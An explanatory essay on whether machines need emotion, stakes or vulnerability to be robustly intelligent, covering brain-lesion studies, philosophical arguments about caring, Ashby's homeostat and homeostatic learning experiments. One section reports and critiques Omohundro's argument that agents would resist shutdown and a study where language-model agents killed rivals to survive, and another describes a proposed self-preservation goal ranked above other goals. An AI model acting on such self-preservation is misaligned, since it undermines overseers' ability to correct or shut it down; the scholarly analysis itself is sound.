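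Bechara and colleagues answered that reversing a choice requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They added that many of their patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which also requires people to change course. Maia and McClelland considered this a different skill. In the sorting test, people switch from one feature of the cards to another, such as from colour to shape, which depends on a different part of the frontal lobes. They also pointed to a direct connection from the ventromedial cortex to the striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting actions. Damage to the part of the striatum that receives this connection causes the same trouble with reversals, which suggests that the signal travels within the brain and doesn't need to pass through the body.

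Even if the trouble lies in reversals, the patients are still less robust than healthy people. A deck that looks the same but stops being worth choosing is a small case of concept shift, and patients with ventromedial damage adapt to it poorly. They may lack a way to let new results change an old preference, but the reordered game does not show that this has to involve the body.

### Does the signal have to come from the body?

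Skin conductance is also an ambiguous measure. In the original game, the bad decks have the largest swings between winning and losing as well as the worst results. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment in which Tomb and colleagues gave the good decks the larger swings. Players chose those decks more often and sweated more before doing so. Damasio's group suggested that the sweating now reflected a positive marker. This is possible, but if people sweat before both good and bad choices, they need some other signal to distinguish the two.

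People with pure autonomic failure provide a more direct test. The nerves that control their sweating, heart rate and blood pressure degenerate, so emotion no longer produces the usual changes in their bodies. Heims and colleagues reported in 2004 that these patients nevertheless performed well on the gambling task. Good performance therefore doesn't require the body loop, at least in adults who have had years of normal bodily reactions to learn from.

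Damasio's theory allows for this result, because the brain can use the as-if loop instead. But that makes the theory harder to test, since normal play fits it with or without normal bodily reactions. The as-if loop also makes the theory less relevant to the claim that intelligence needs a body. If a pattern inside the brain can replace bodily reactions, the body may be needed only to teach the brain which pattern to use.

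Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence reviewed the evidence in 2006 and noted how much of it came from the Iowa Gambling Task. They judged the hypothesis an elegant account of how emotion influences decisions, but thought it needed more experimental support to remain tenable. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, still presents it as one of the main explanations of how people learn the game, alongside cognitive explanations. The review stresses that the hypothesis gives cognition a role too, with emotion coming first and helping explicit knowledge to develop. Maia and McClelland had cast doubt on whether emotion comes first.

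There is good evidence that ventromedial damage is linked to poor practical decisions, but much weaker evidence that the loss of a bodily signal explains the link. This is because the same region helps both to produce bodily reactions and to revise preferences, and an injury usually affects more than one of its functions.

### A gamble that rewards weaker emotions

If emotion usually improves decisions, people with impaired emotions should do worse at most games of chance. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, found a game at which they did better. Damasio and Bechara were among the researchers. Each player began with $20 and in each of 20 rounds could keep $1 or bet it on the toss of a coin. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50. The expected value of a bet was therefore

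0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.25,

compared with $1 for not betting. A player who bet every time could expect to finish with $25. She would end up with less than $20 only if she won seven or fewer of the 20 tosses, which has a probability of about 13 per cent.

Fifteen patients had damage in regions involved in emotion: eight in the orbitofrontal cortex (which overlaps with the ventromedial region), three in the amygdala, and four in areas that map the body. The researchers compared them with 19 healthy people and seven patients whose damage lay elsewhere. The expected earnings in the table are based on how often each group bet and an average gain of 25 cents a bet.

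| Group | Rounds in which they bet | Rounds in which they bet after a loss | Expected earnings | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with emotion-related damage | 83.7% | 85.2% | about $24.20 | $25.70 |
| Healthy people | 57.6% | 40.5% | about $22.90 | $22.80 |
| Patients with other damage | 60.7% | 37.1% | about $23.00 | $20.07 |

All three groups bet often at the start. The healthy people and the comparison patients then grew cautious, especially after losing, although losing one toss does not change the odds of the next. The patients with emotion-related damage bet just as readily after a loss as after a win.

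The earnings exaggerate the advantage of the players with impaired emotions. They averaged more than the $25 that someone could expect from betting every time, so they must have been partly lucky. Their greater willingness to bet accounts for about $1.30 of the $2.90 by which they beat the healthy players, and luck accounts for the rest. The large difference in how often the two groups bet is therefore better evidence than the difference in earnings.

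These same patients had done poorly on the Iowa Gambling Task, where a loss is a sign that the deck may be bad and people who ignore it keep losing. In the coin game everyone knows the odds, so a loss carries no new information and ignoring it is the right response. The patients didn't need to understand the odds better than anyone else. If the coin had paid $1.50 instead of $2.50, the same indifference to losses would have cost them money.

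Shiv and colleagues similarly suggest that emotion may help when people don't know the probabilities and hinder when they do, though they add that their experiment can't establish this. They also repeat a story from *Descartes' Error* about a patient with ventromedial damage who drove over a patch of ice where other drivers panicked, braked and skidded. He remembered not to brake, steered gently and drove on. Affect is a rough guide that works well in some situations, and a system that has a better guide for a given situation would do better to use it.

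### From a damaged brain to a machine

Elliot scored well on intelligence tests, so his case can't show that the abilities they measure depend on emotion. It is evidence about practical judgement, such as choosing a business partner or deciding which of the day's tasks matters. Practical judgement is closer to robust intelligence than a test score is, because daily life changes and people have to notice the changes for themselves. Elliot and patients like him therefore support the view that affect contributes to robust intelligence in humans, though researchers disagree about how.

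The case is less useful as evidence that good judgement depends on having something at stake. Elliot had a living body that needed food and rest, and he had a job, savings and a marriage to lose. He lost all three and still didn't learn to choose better, so having something at stake was evidently not enough. Damasio can fairly reply that the injury disconnected Elliot's decisions from what was at stake. But then giving a machine needs would not by itself give it good judgement, because its designers would also have to connect those needs to its choices in the right way.

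The larger problem is that an injury removes a part from a system that developed to rely on it. When power steering fails, a car becomes very hard to steer, often harder than a car built without it. Similarly, Elliot's brain had developed around a connection between memory and emotion, and surgery cut that connection when he was 35. His difficulties show what human decisions normally rely on, but not how well a system designed from the start to work without emotion would decide.

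A traditional chess program looks ahead at possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. Without its scoring function, it could still list every legal move but would have no basis for choosing among them. This resembles Elliot's remark that he still wouldn't know what to do, although the program never had emotions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has discussed a similar patient and compared emotion to a value function. Such cases fit the view that anything that makes decisions needs some way to rank its options, but they don't show whether the ranking must come from bodily needs.

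A machine that behaves like Elliot may not have the same underlying problem. If a language model passes difficult exams but mismanages a small business over several months, it may lack something that serves the same function as affect. It may also have lost track of earlier decisions, or have had too little training on long tasks. Doctors could compare Elliot's behavior before and after his operation, but to make a similar comparison, engineers would first have to build a matching model that had affect or needs.

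## The argument that a system needs something at stake

Elliot had plenty to lose and still judged badly, so having something at stake does not guarantee good judgement. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that it is still necessary. They hold that a system whose goals all come from outside cannot care about what it does, and so cannot tell what matters in a situation it has never met. Man and Damasio raise a recent version of this much older complaint when they ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues.

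### From metabolism to relevance

The philosopher Hans Jonas objected to the way cybernetics, the science of control by feedback, explained purpose. Cyberneticists pointed to devices such as a torpedo that steers itself towards its target. Jonas replied that purpose requires a centre of concern between sensing and moving, as well as those two abilities. Froese and Ziemke (2009) quote his reason in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. A feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, but an organism exists only by constantly rebuilding itself from food and energy, and it cannot be restarted once this metabolism has failed. Because it is always "threatened with extinction, it is concerned in existing".

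John Haugeland, an American philosopher, reached a similar view by thinking about language. Early language programs could not work out what "it" refers to in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". A person knows that "it" is the raincoat because she knows what people do with wet clothes. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, discusses such obstacles and ends with the one Haugeland thought deepest, that "computers don't give a damn". They have no sense of self that experience could enlarge or diminish. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), an article on his early work, argues that caring and being able to take responsibility make understanding possible. On this view, engineers couldn't build a machine that understands and then add caring afterwards.

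Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, applied Jonas's argument to robots. Engineers had by then built robots that reacted well to their surroundings, but Di Paolo wrote that one could say only figuratively that such a robot "cares about what it is doing". In his theory, life is precarious because the processes that make up an organism would run down if they stopped supporting one another. But survival is all or nothing, so for some situations to be better or worse than others, the organism also needs *adaptivity*, the ability to detect that it is drifting towards the limits of survival and to change course in time.

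Building on these ideas, Froese and Ziemke require an AI system to produce and maintain itself and to be adaptive. They do not accept a simulated need as a substitute. They discuss a robot that had one input for hunger and one for thirst. They call it metaphorical at best to say that this robot wanted to drink, because the inputs represent hunger and thirst only to an observer.

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) connect caring with intelligence most directly. They contrast "small worlds", such as chess, where the pieces, moves and winning conditions are already specified, with the "large world" that organisms live in. A cook who smells something odd could attend to countless features of her kitchen, too many to search through, and she has no list of the ones that matter. Deciding where to look would take another search, which would also have to be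 limited, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't help, because she must first recognise which rule fits.

According to a 2024 paper co-written by John Vervaeke, organisms can pick out what is relevant because they want something. If nothing is good or bad for a system, nothing can be relevant to it, and true motivation "can only arise from precariousness". A system that cannot perish, or at least suffer strain or damage, "has no reason to act". The paper extends a theory of relevance in human thinking, which Vervaeke helped develop in 2012, to every living thing, including bacteria.

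### The premises, and two meanings of "care"

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A machine's goals all come from outside it.
2. A system whose goals all come from outside does not care about what it does, because caring requires that its own existence be at stake.
3. A system that does not care cannot tell what matters in a new situation.
4. Robust intelligence requires telling what matters in new situations.

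If all four premises are true, they establish the necessity claim that no machine of this kind can be robustly intelligent and that a machine would need stakes of its own to become so.

The word "care" can describe behaviour or experience. In the behavioural sense, a system cares about an outcome if it favours that outcome, gives up other things for it and returns to it after an interruption. A system cares in the experiential sense only if it feels something when things go well or badly. The third premise is plausible in the behavioural sense, since a system that favours no outcome has no basis for attending to one thing rather than another. But a delivery robot that reroutes around a closed road favours an outcome, so to deny that it cares, a defender of the second premise needs another sense of the word, usually the experiential one.

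Froese and Ziemke move from caring to consciousness within a few lines. They quote Di Paolo on robots that care only figuratively, then restate the point in Thomas Nagel's well-known phrase for consciousness, saying there is nothing it is "like to be" such a system. Jaeger and colleagues can't make the same move, because they think bacteria pick out what is relevant without any awareness of doing so. For them, a goal belongs to an organism because the organism makes itself. Their argument therefore doesn't rely on consciousness, but they have to explain why an organism's own goal should guide attention better than one supplied by someone else.

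### Stakes and vulnerability in four cases

It is easier to establish whether a system has something at stake than whether it cares. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, a paper with Damasio among its authors, define an agent's health as its likelihood of avoiding, over some period, states from which it can't recover. Write *H*(*x*, *a*) for the health of a system that is in condition *x* and takes action *a*. The system has stakes when *H* differs between at least two of the actions open to it. The size of the stakes is

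*S*(*x*) = max *H*(*x*, *a*) − min *H*(*x*, *a*),

where the maximum and minimum range over those actions. If a mouse has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the night in its burrow and a 90 per cent chance in an open field, its choice between them has stakes of nine percentage points.

Here, a system is vulnerable if its chance of returning to its normal range by its own efforts falls as its condition worsens, because the damage impairs the sensing, deciding or acting that repair requires. Christov-Moore and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any sensitivity to the surroundings that threatens an agent's survival.

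A chess program that can lose a game and then play another has nothing at stake. If a developer plays two such programs against each other and deletes the loser, both have something at stake, but each plays exactly as before because nothing in its calculations represents the deletion. Stakes can change a system's decisions only if information about them reaches whatever makes the decisions, or if deletion weeds out one kind of program over many rounds. Candia-Rivera's *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) makes a related distinction between internal signals that help control a machine and "passive telemetry", which has no influence on control.

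Whether a **simulated creature that can "die"** has something at stake depends on what counts as the system. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the creature starves or falls off a cliff, and the computer puts it back at the start. The creature had something at stake during that run, but the program that controls it survived and may have learned from the death. Christov-Moore and colleagues therefore don't count a state as death if an outside reset undoes it. The creature could also be vulnerable, for example if hunger blurred its vision. Real mortality would make learning harder in one respect, because the program could no longer learn from its own fatal mistakes, just as an animal can't.

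A server that sells translations to pay its electricity bill has a real stake in translating well, because it loses power if it earns nothing. It becomes vulnerable if a low balance also forces it onto a slower processor, which makes its translations worse. Jonas would still distinguish the server from an organism, because the server continues to exist when the power is off, and anyone who pays the bill can restart it. Engineers can give a system this weaker kind of stake today, whereas Froese and Ziemke concede that an artificial agent with a full metabolism is impractical, if not impossible.

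The last case is a **salaried expert judging a matter whose outcome cannot affect her**. An astronomer has to decide whether a star dims because a planet passes in front of it or because the telescope is faulty. Her salary, health and job are the same either way. She has a living body, so she has stakes in general, but in this decision *S* is zero. She may still judge it very well, and courts prefer judges who have no personal stake in the verdict.

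### Whether goals from outside can be a system's own

The first premise is true of present machines in that people choose their original goals, though a machine may form many intermediate goals itself. It is less clear that organisms are different. A bacterium did not choose to stay alive any more than a chess program chose to win. Natural selection produced bacteria that behave in ways that keep them alive. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the bacterium also produces the body that pursues the goal, whereas no computer manufactures its own chips. This is a real difference in how the system comes to exist, but it doesn't show that the system will pursue its goals more intelligently.

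Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that grounding meaning in precarious life does not "strictly follow from some logical necessity", and they ask readers to judge the argument by the coherence it brings to their theory. Human examples count against a strict link between meaning and survival. A dying woman may spend her last week arranging her grandchildren's schooling, for instance, though this can't prolong her life. The server's existence depends on what it does, but this alone gives no reason to think that it cares about anything in more than a behavioural sense.

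One could reply that the woman cares because something other than her survival is at stake. *Transforming Agency* (2024), a paper on the status of language models, notes that human goals can "transcend mere biological values" and describes a person as a mesh of habits that asserts its own identity through action. The woman might then have her identity as a grandmother at stake, and the astronomer her identity as a careful scientist. If so, caring doesn't require that a particular action affect survival, and a defender of the argument must explain why no program could acquire that kind of identity.

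### Self-preservation that nobody built in

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running. His example was a robot built to play chess. The robot can't win games while it is off, so if it understands this and can act on it, it has a reason to resist being turned off, even if its designers never mentioned survival.

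The argument doesn't apply to an agent that can't foresee its own shutdown, or to one whose goal would be achieved just as well if it were shut down. But it still weakens the second premise, because an agent can act to preserve itself for the sake of a goal it was given from outside.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) looked for self-preservation in language models by placing them in an adapted version of Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. On a 30 by 30 grid, each agent lost two units of energy when it moved and one when it stayed put, and gained 50 for reaching an energy source. An agent that ran out of energy died and was removed. Agents could also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The prompt included these rules but no goal of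 surviving.

In one test, two agents began side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to get more. In some runs, the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." In another test, they told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps, warning that the way led through poison and that stepping on it would soon be fatal. The table shows how often each model attacked its neighbour and how often it followed the instruction despite the poison.

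| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the instruction despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

On a safe route, every model except GPT-4o mini always followed the instruction. Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts", but a general instinct should show up in both tests, and it often doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials, yet it usually avoided the poison.

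The samples also seem small. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times out of six by default and once out of six after the sentence about a game. Even if the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami offer a likely explanation for the behaviour. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive, and may reproduce those patterns in similar situations. The prompts encouraged this by telling agents that they could "die", showing them how many steps they had "survived", listing their descendants and asking them to describe their "thoughts and feelings". The researchers got similar results when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording, but the prompts still mentioned dying.

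Imitation explains some of the results better than Omohundro's argument does. The agents in the two-agent test had no task, so they had no outside goal that staying alive would serve. In another experiment, agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced without being told to, although this used up their energy and did nothing for their own survival. Living things do the same in the texts the models learned from. The treasure test fits Omohundro's argument better, because an agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure had no reason to enter the poison.

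The effect of the game sentence is hard to interpret. The sentence left the energy rules unchanged, so an agent that attacked less was responding to the description of its situation. But a person with a strong wish to live would also relax on hearing that the danger was only a game. Death in the simulation also did not harm the language model itself, which could play the next round as well as before.

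### Borrowed concern

A defender of the argument can say that an organism's concern for its existence is its own, while a machine's is derived from something else. Omohundro's chess robot values its existence only because it values winning, and a language model that begs for its life may be repeating what people have written. Deciding whether this distinction matters for intelligence requires asking what observable difference it would make.

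If the chess robot protects itself only in order to win, it should stop doing so when someone cancels its goal, whereas a mouse with nothing to do still avoids cats. The robot should also accept being replaced by an equally good player. To test whether an agent's concern for itself is borrowed from human text, researchers could change the vocabulary but keep the consequences the same, for example by replacing "energy" with "counter" and "you die" with "the run ends". If the agent then stopped trying to stay in operation, that would suggest its earlier efforts were imitation.

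These tests could show where self-preservation comes from, but not that borrowed concern leads to worse thinking, because the robot and the mouse may protect themselves equally well while the robot's goal is in force. For the argument to hold, agents with their own stakes must also notice unfamiliar threats or opportunities that otherwise similar agents miss. If they show no such advantage however novel the situation, the distinction between borrowed and original concern may still matter to philosophers, but it gives engineers no reason to build machines with stakes of their own.

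### Telling what matters without a stake

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which links caring to competence. Jaeger and colleagues describe relevance as a function of an organism's goals and of how the situation promotes or impedes them. A goal from outside can play the same role in that function. The astronomer may notice that the star dims whenever a heater on the telescope switches on. Nobody told her that the heater mattered, but it did because her task was to find out why the star dimmed. It would have mattered just as much if she had chosen the question herself.

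Organisms also face the problem of searching endlessly for what to search, so something must stop that search. Jaeger and colleagues argue that evolution does this for bacteria, which acquired automatic responses to sugar and toxins over many generations of trial and error. Training can do the same for a neural network by strengthening whichever connections help with the task, without anyone listing the relevant features beforehand. Jaeger and colleagues object, correctly, that a programmer still fixes the frame within which the training happens. But a bacterium also inherits its receptors, and by their account it can't learn a new response within its lifetime, so having its existence at stake doesn't make it good at handling novelty.

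They also argue that no algorithm could capture the whole process of finding what is relevant. They compare this to Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich formal system contains truths it can't prove. Even if they are right, we can't infer from incompleteness how well a machine will perform. They accept that an algorithm can partly mimic the process, and a partial imitation might be better than a person's judgement, which is also limited. *Realize What Matters* (2026) translates Vervaeke's theory into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. It describes relevance as specific to a task and emerging through interaction with the environment, and neither condition requires the system to be mortal.

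Two of the argument's sources support it less than one might expect. In Eurozine's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland says he had noticed that early language programs failed in practice and tried to explain why. Language models now easily handle sentences like the one about the raincoat, so a lack of care is no longer needed to explain that failure. Froese and Ziemke were mainly trying to understand natural minds. They accept that robots without concerns of their own can behave robustly and flexibly under changing conditions, and that from an engineer's point of view the missing concern "might not be relevant".

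The fourth premise, that robust intelligence requires telling what matters in new situations, follows almost directly from the definition of robust intelligence.

Christov-Moore and colleagues make a more modest argument for stakes, which doesn't mention caring. They reason that an agent that could be destroyed at any time has to keep its options open over a long future. To do this, it must learn how its surroundings work, including what causes what, and this knowledge carries over to new problems better than a habit tied to one task. They outline a framework for testing this but report no experiment. If they are right, stakes would help because almost anything in the world can affect survival, whereas a narrow goal like winning at chess involves very little of it. A broad enough goal set from outside might have the same effect, so a fair test would have to give the same broad goal to agents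 with and without stakes.

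## The proposal for feeling machines and the first tests of it

Engineers built self-regulating machines long before anyone proposed building one that feels. Two of them, one made of magnets and switches and the other simulated on a computer, show how much self-regulation is possible when nothing is at stake for the machine.

### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed a machine he called the homeostat. He wanted to explain how a brain can recover from a disturbance that neither evolution nor experience has prepared it for. *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence* credits his 1952 book, *Design for a Brain*, with establishing the principles for applying homeostasis to machine intelligence.

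The homeostat consisted of four connected boxes, each with a pivoting magnet on top. The position of each magnet controlled an electric current that flowed to all four boxes, and the currents pushed the magnets. A nudge to one magnet therefore travelled through the machine and came back. A nudge that came back at half its strength each time would soon die away, but one that came back 20 per cent stronger each time would be about 38 times as strong after 20 rounds, and the magnets would swing to the ends of their range.

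The outcome depended on how strongly, and in which direction, each box affected the others. When a magnet strayed too far from the centre, a rotary switch in its box moved to the next of 25 positions and changed those connections. Ashby had taken the values from a table of random numbers, so the switch moved without any information about which position would help. It kept moving until the magnet stayed near the centre. The four switches offered 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby could reverse a connection by hand, and the switches would move through one setting after another until the machine was stable again.

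Random search of this kind is impractically slow in a large machine. Ashby imagined a system of 1,000 parts, each with a 50 per cent chance of success each second. If all of them had to succeed in the same second, the search would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. If the parts searched one at a time, each stopping once it succeeded, the search would take about 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. He concluded that a large adaptive system needs parts that can settle more or less independently.

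Man and Damasio's first illustration in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* is the homeostat, which they credit with "some self-restoring stability". But the homeostat had nothing at stake, because a magnet at the end of its range didn't harm the machine or slow the switches that would correct it. Its only task was to stay stable. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter compared it to a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed and then goes back to sleep.

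### Di Paolo's robots

Ezequiel Di Paolo applied Ashby's idea to a simulated robot in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000). The robot had wheels, two light sensors and a small neural network, and it had to drive up to one light after another. Each artificial neuron's incoming connections stayed the same while its activity was within a normal range. When the activity rose too high or fell too low, those connections changed until it was back in range.

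Di Paolo designed the robots by simulated evolution, favouring those that approached the lights and whose neurons stayed in range while they did so. He then swapped the two sensors, so that a light on the left registered as a light on the right, a problem no robot had met during its evolution. At first the robots drove away from the lights. Their neurons went out of range, their connections changed, and in time robots began to approach the lights again. Similarly, people who wear goggles that reverse left and right blunder about at first but can move around well after days or weeks.

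The weakness of the design is that driving towards a light doesn't by itself keep a neuron in range. Evolution had linked the two, but after the swap the neurons might settle within range while the robot was driving in circles, and then nothing would prompt further change. Hiroyuki Iizuka and Di Paolo worked on this problem in a 2008 paper aimed at "improving the link between internal and behavioural stability".

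The robot also lost nothing if it missed every light. The experiment therefore supports the idea that regulating internal variables can help a machine adapt to a disruption its designers did not prepare it for, but it doesn't show that the machine needs to have something at stake. If anything, the robot's recovery is evidence that a machine with nothing at stake can be robust in at least one respect.

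### The 2019 proposal

Man and Damasio wanted the internal variables to matter to the machine. They proposed building it from soft materials that can stretch, tear or be punctured, and letting it sense when this happens. Engineers usually protect a robot by making it tougher.

Some of the materials already existed. They cite a study of an electronic skin made of rubber filled with droplets of liquid metal. A cut or puncture bursts the droplets, and the metal runs together into a conductive path that lets a circuit locate the damage. They also cite studies of electronics that repair themselves after a cut, a robot arm modelled on an octopus's, and devices powered by living muscle cells.

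Besides sensing damage, the machine has to learn what causes it. The second part of the proposal therefore joins an internal map of the machine's condition to its map of the world. Man and Damasio drew on Damasio's 1989 theory that some brain regions bind signals from separate senses, and on neural networks that learn what sights and sounds have in common. Suppose a soft robot tears its skin on a thorn bush. If a single network receives signals from both the camera and the skin, the sight of another thorn bush could reactivate the pattern for torn skin before the robot touches the bush. This resembles Damasio's "as if body loop", in which the brain reproduces a bodily reaction without the body having to react first.

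The third part is a goal of self-preservation that ranks above the machine's other goals. For example, a robot that had to fetch a box from across a hot floor would weigh the errand against the likely damage to its feet. Since a machine that puts itself first could be dangerous, Man and Damasio also suggested empathy as a safeguard.

They claimed three benefits for such machines:

1. The machines would have equivalents to feelings.
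2. They would work better across a range of environments.
3. They would give scientists a way to study feeling, intelligence and consciousness.

The first benefit depends on what counts as an equivalent. A signal that rises as the skin tears and makes the robot pull away would be affect in the sense used here, but it would not show whether the robot felt anything. The second benefit is the advantage claim. The third could be true even if the first two were false, because scientists would also learn something if a soft robot proved no more adaptable than a hard one.

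The article set out a research programme and reported no experiment. The main difficulty with the programme is that a machine that can tear will sometimes tear, and what it learns from the damage has to be worth more than the damage. Engineers could also put the same sensors on a tougher body. That machine would learn from impacts while taking less damage, so a fair test of vulnerability would have to compare the soft robot with the tougher one rather than with a robot that has no damage sensors.

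### A classifier that can change its own learning rate

Three years later, Man and Damasio published an experiment with Hartmut Neven of Google. They used a simulated neural network that recognises images, rather than a soft robot, and made one of the network's internal variables, the learning rate, depend on what it recognised.

The *learning rate* controls how much a network changes in response to each error. Training works out, for each connection, a number *g* that says how the error would change if the connection became slightly stronger. It then changes the strength *w* of the connection by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error:

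new *w* = *w* − *η* × *g*,

where *η* is the learning rate. If *g* is 2 and the learning rate is 0.005, the strength falls by 0.01. When the rate is too low, the network is slow to correct its mistakes. When it is too high, each new example overwrites too much of what the network learned from earlier ones.

The images came from two standard collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits from 0 to 9, and Fashion-MNIST contains ten kinds of clothing, such as shirts and boots. In the digit version, each digit has an effect on the learning rate. Some digits raise it and others lower it, in steps of 0.0005. The network can accept a digit, in which case the effect takes place, or reject it. One update works roughly like this:

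1. The network sees an image and predicts that it is a "7". Its learning rate is 0.005.
2. Suppose 7s raise the rate. Accepting this one would make the rate 0.005 + 0.0005 = 0.0055.
3. The network uses a memory of 100 items to judge whether the new rate would serve it better than the old one.
4. If so, the network accepts the 7 and its rate becomes 0.0055. If not, it rejects the 7 and stays at 0.005.
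5. The network also learns from the correct label, at whichever rate it now has.

Each step is a tenth of the starting rate, so ten accepted steps upwards would double it. If 7s lowered the rate instead, the options would be to keep it at 0.005 or lower it to 0.0045.

Like the drinker who has to tell coffee from beer, the network is meant to use its judgements to manage the state they depend on. A network that recognises digits well can choose those that benefit it. Man and colleagues conclude that accurate recognition is "desirable to the agent itself" and describe the network as having "skin in the game".

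### How the learners performed

To create concept shift, Man and colleagues swapped labels during training. After a swap of 3 and 8, for example, the correct answer to an image of a 3 is "8" and vice versa, though the images themselves don't change. A network that had classified every digit correctly would suddenly be wrong about these two, which make up about a fifth of the images. It would have to unlearn the old answers as well as learn the new ones.

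The number of swaps ranged from none to 500 per epoch, which is one pass through the training images. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so if an epoch includes them all, 500 swaps amount to one every 120 images. The researchers compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and another whose rate changed at random, running each condition 20 times.

When the labels never changed, the homeostatic network did slightly worse. It did better when they changed often, and its advantage was largest at the highest rates of change. The pattern was similar for digits and clothing. It also did well in a further test in which the rate of change itself varied. Man and colleagues are a little more restrained about these results in their abstract in the 2024 programme of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, where they write that adding vulnerability "can confer some benefits".

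Simple arithmetic shows why a flexible learning rate would help. If each new example removes 1 per cent of an outdated association, about 30 per cent of it (0.99¹²⁰) remains after 120 examples. If the learning rate doubles and each example removes 2 per cent, only about 9 per cent remains. The higher rate is therefore much better in a fast-changing world. In a stable world there is nothing to unlearn, and a higher rate mostly makes the network adjust too much to unusual images. This would explain both the large gain under rapid change and the small loss when nothing changes.

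The same arithmetic applies to any network that can raise its learning rate at the right time, whatever triggers the increase. The results are good evidence that an adjustable rate helps under concept shift, but comparison with the two control networks can't establish whether a need helps.

### The missing controls

The homeostatic network differs from the constant one in two ways. Digits affect its learning rate, and it checks each proposed change against its memory before accepting it. The random network has a changing rate but no such check. Testing a network with the check but no link between digits and learning rate would separate the effects of these two differences.

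| Network | What proposes a new rate | What decides whether to keep it | Did the experiment include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| Random rate | Chance | Nothing | Yes |
| Homeostatic | The digit | The check against memory | Yes |
| Coin toss with check | Chance | The check against memory | No |
| Search in both directions | Both directions tried every time | The check against memory | No |

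In the homeostatic network, the digit seems only to determine whether the network tries a higher or a lower rate. The check against memory then determines whether the network accepts the change. A coin toss could choose the direction just as well. A network that tried both directions every time should do at least as well, because it would never have to wait for a suitable digit. If the labels had just changed and the next five digits all led the homeostatic network to try a lower rate, it could only reject each reduction.

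If the coin-toss network matched the homeostatic one, the benefit would come from searching for a good learning rate, and the need would add nothing. If the homeostatic network still did better, something about the link between digits and learning rate would have to be helping, which would support the claim of an advantage. The comparison would take only a small change to the program.

Another useful control would be a network with the best constant rate for each speed of change. This would be the fairest comparison, because a rate that suits a stable world will perform poorly in a changing one. The homeostatic network might still keep its advantage when the speed itself varied, since the control could not adjust its rate.

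Man and colleagues also did not compare their network with an adaptive optimiser, a training method that adjusts its own step sizes. The best known is Adam. For each connection, Adam keeps a running average of recent values of *g* and another of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a connection whose *g* keeps the same sign takes larger steps than one whose *g* keeps changing sign. Adam does this without simulating any needs, and programmers can add it with a line of code.

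Researchers had also built learners specifically for changing conditions. Richard Sutton's *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* (1992) tested a method that learns a separate learning rate for each input. Only five of the learner's 20 inputs affected the right answer. Every 20 examples, one of the five reversed its effect while the inputs themselves looked the same as before, a change called concept shift. Sutton's method raised the learning rates of the inputs that mattered, lowered the others, and made much smaller errors than a learner with a single fixed rate.

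A more recent method deals directly with the need to forget. Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, let a network's connections drift back towards the values from which training began. The size of the drift depends on a number *γ* between 0 and 1, which the method estimates from the incoming data. Leaving out a random component, a connection's strength becomes

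*γ* × current strength + (1 − *γ*) × starting strength.

When nothing has changed, *γ* stays near 1 and the network keeps what it has learned. After a large change, *γ* falls and the network loses more of what it has learned. For example, if *γ* is 0.9, a connection whose strength started at 0 and is now 0.8 drops to 0.72.

Adapting to concept shift clearly doesn't require needs, since engineers had achieved it without them 30 years earlier. Nobody can know whether Sutton's method or that of Galashov and colleagues would beat the homeostatic network at swapped digits without running them on the same task. But to support even the advantage claim, the homeostatic network would have to do something these methods can't, or do the same thing better.

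### Does a mistake hurt the learner?

Vulnerability is supposed to make accurate recognition matter to the network, which can happen only if mistakes harm the network. In the coffee example, a mistake does harm the drinker, because beer makes her drowsier whatever she thinks it is.

The classifier doesn't seem to work this way. In the paper's outline of the program, the learning rate changes according to the digit that the network predicted, not the one in the image. Suppose that 7s raise the rate and 1s lower it. If the network mistakes a 1 for a 7 and accepts it, the rate goes up as predicted, even though the 1 should have lowered it.

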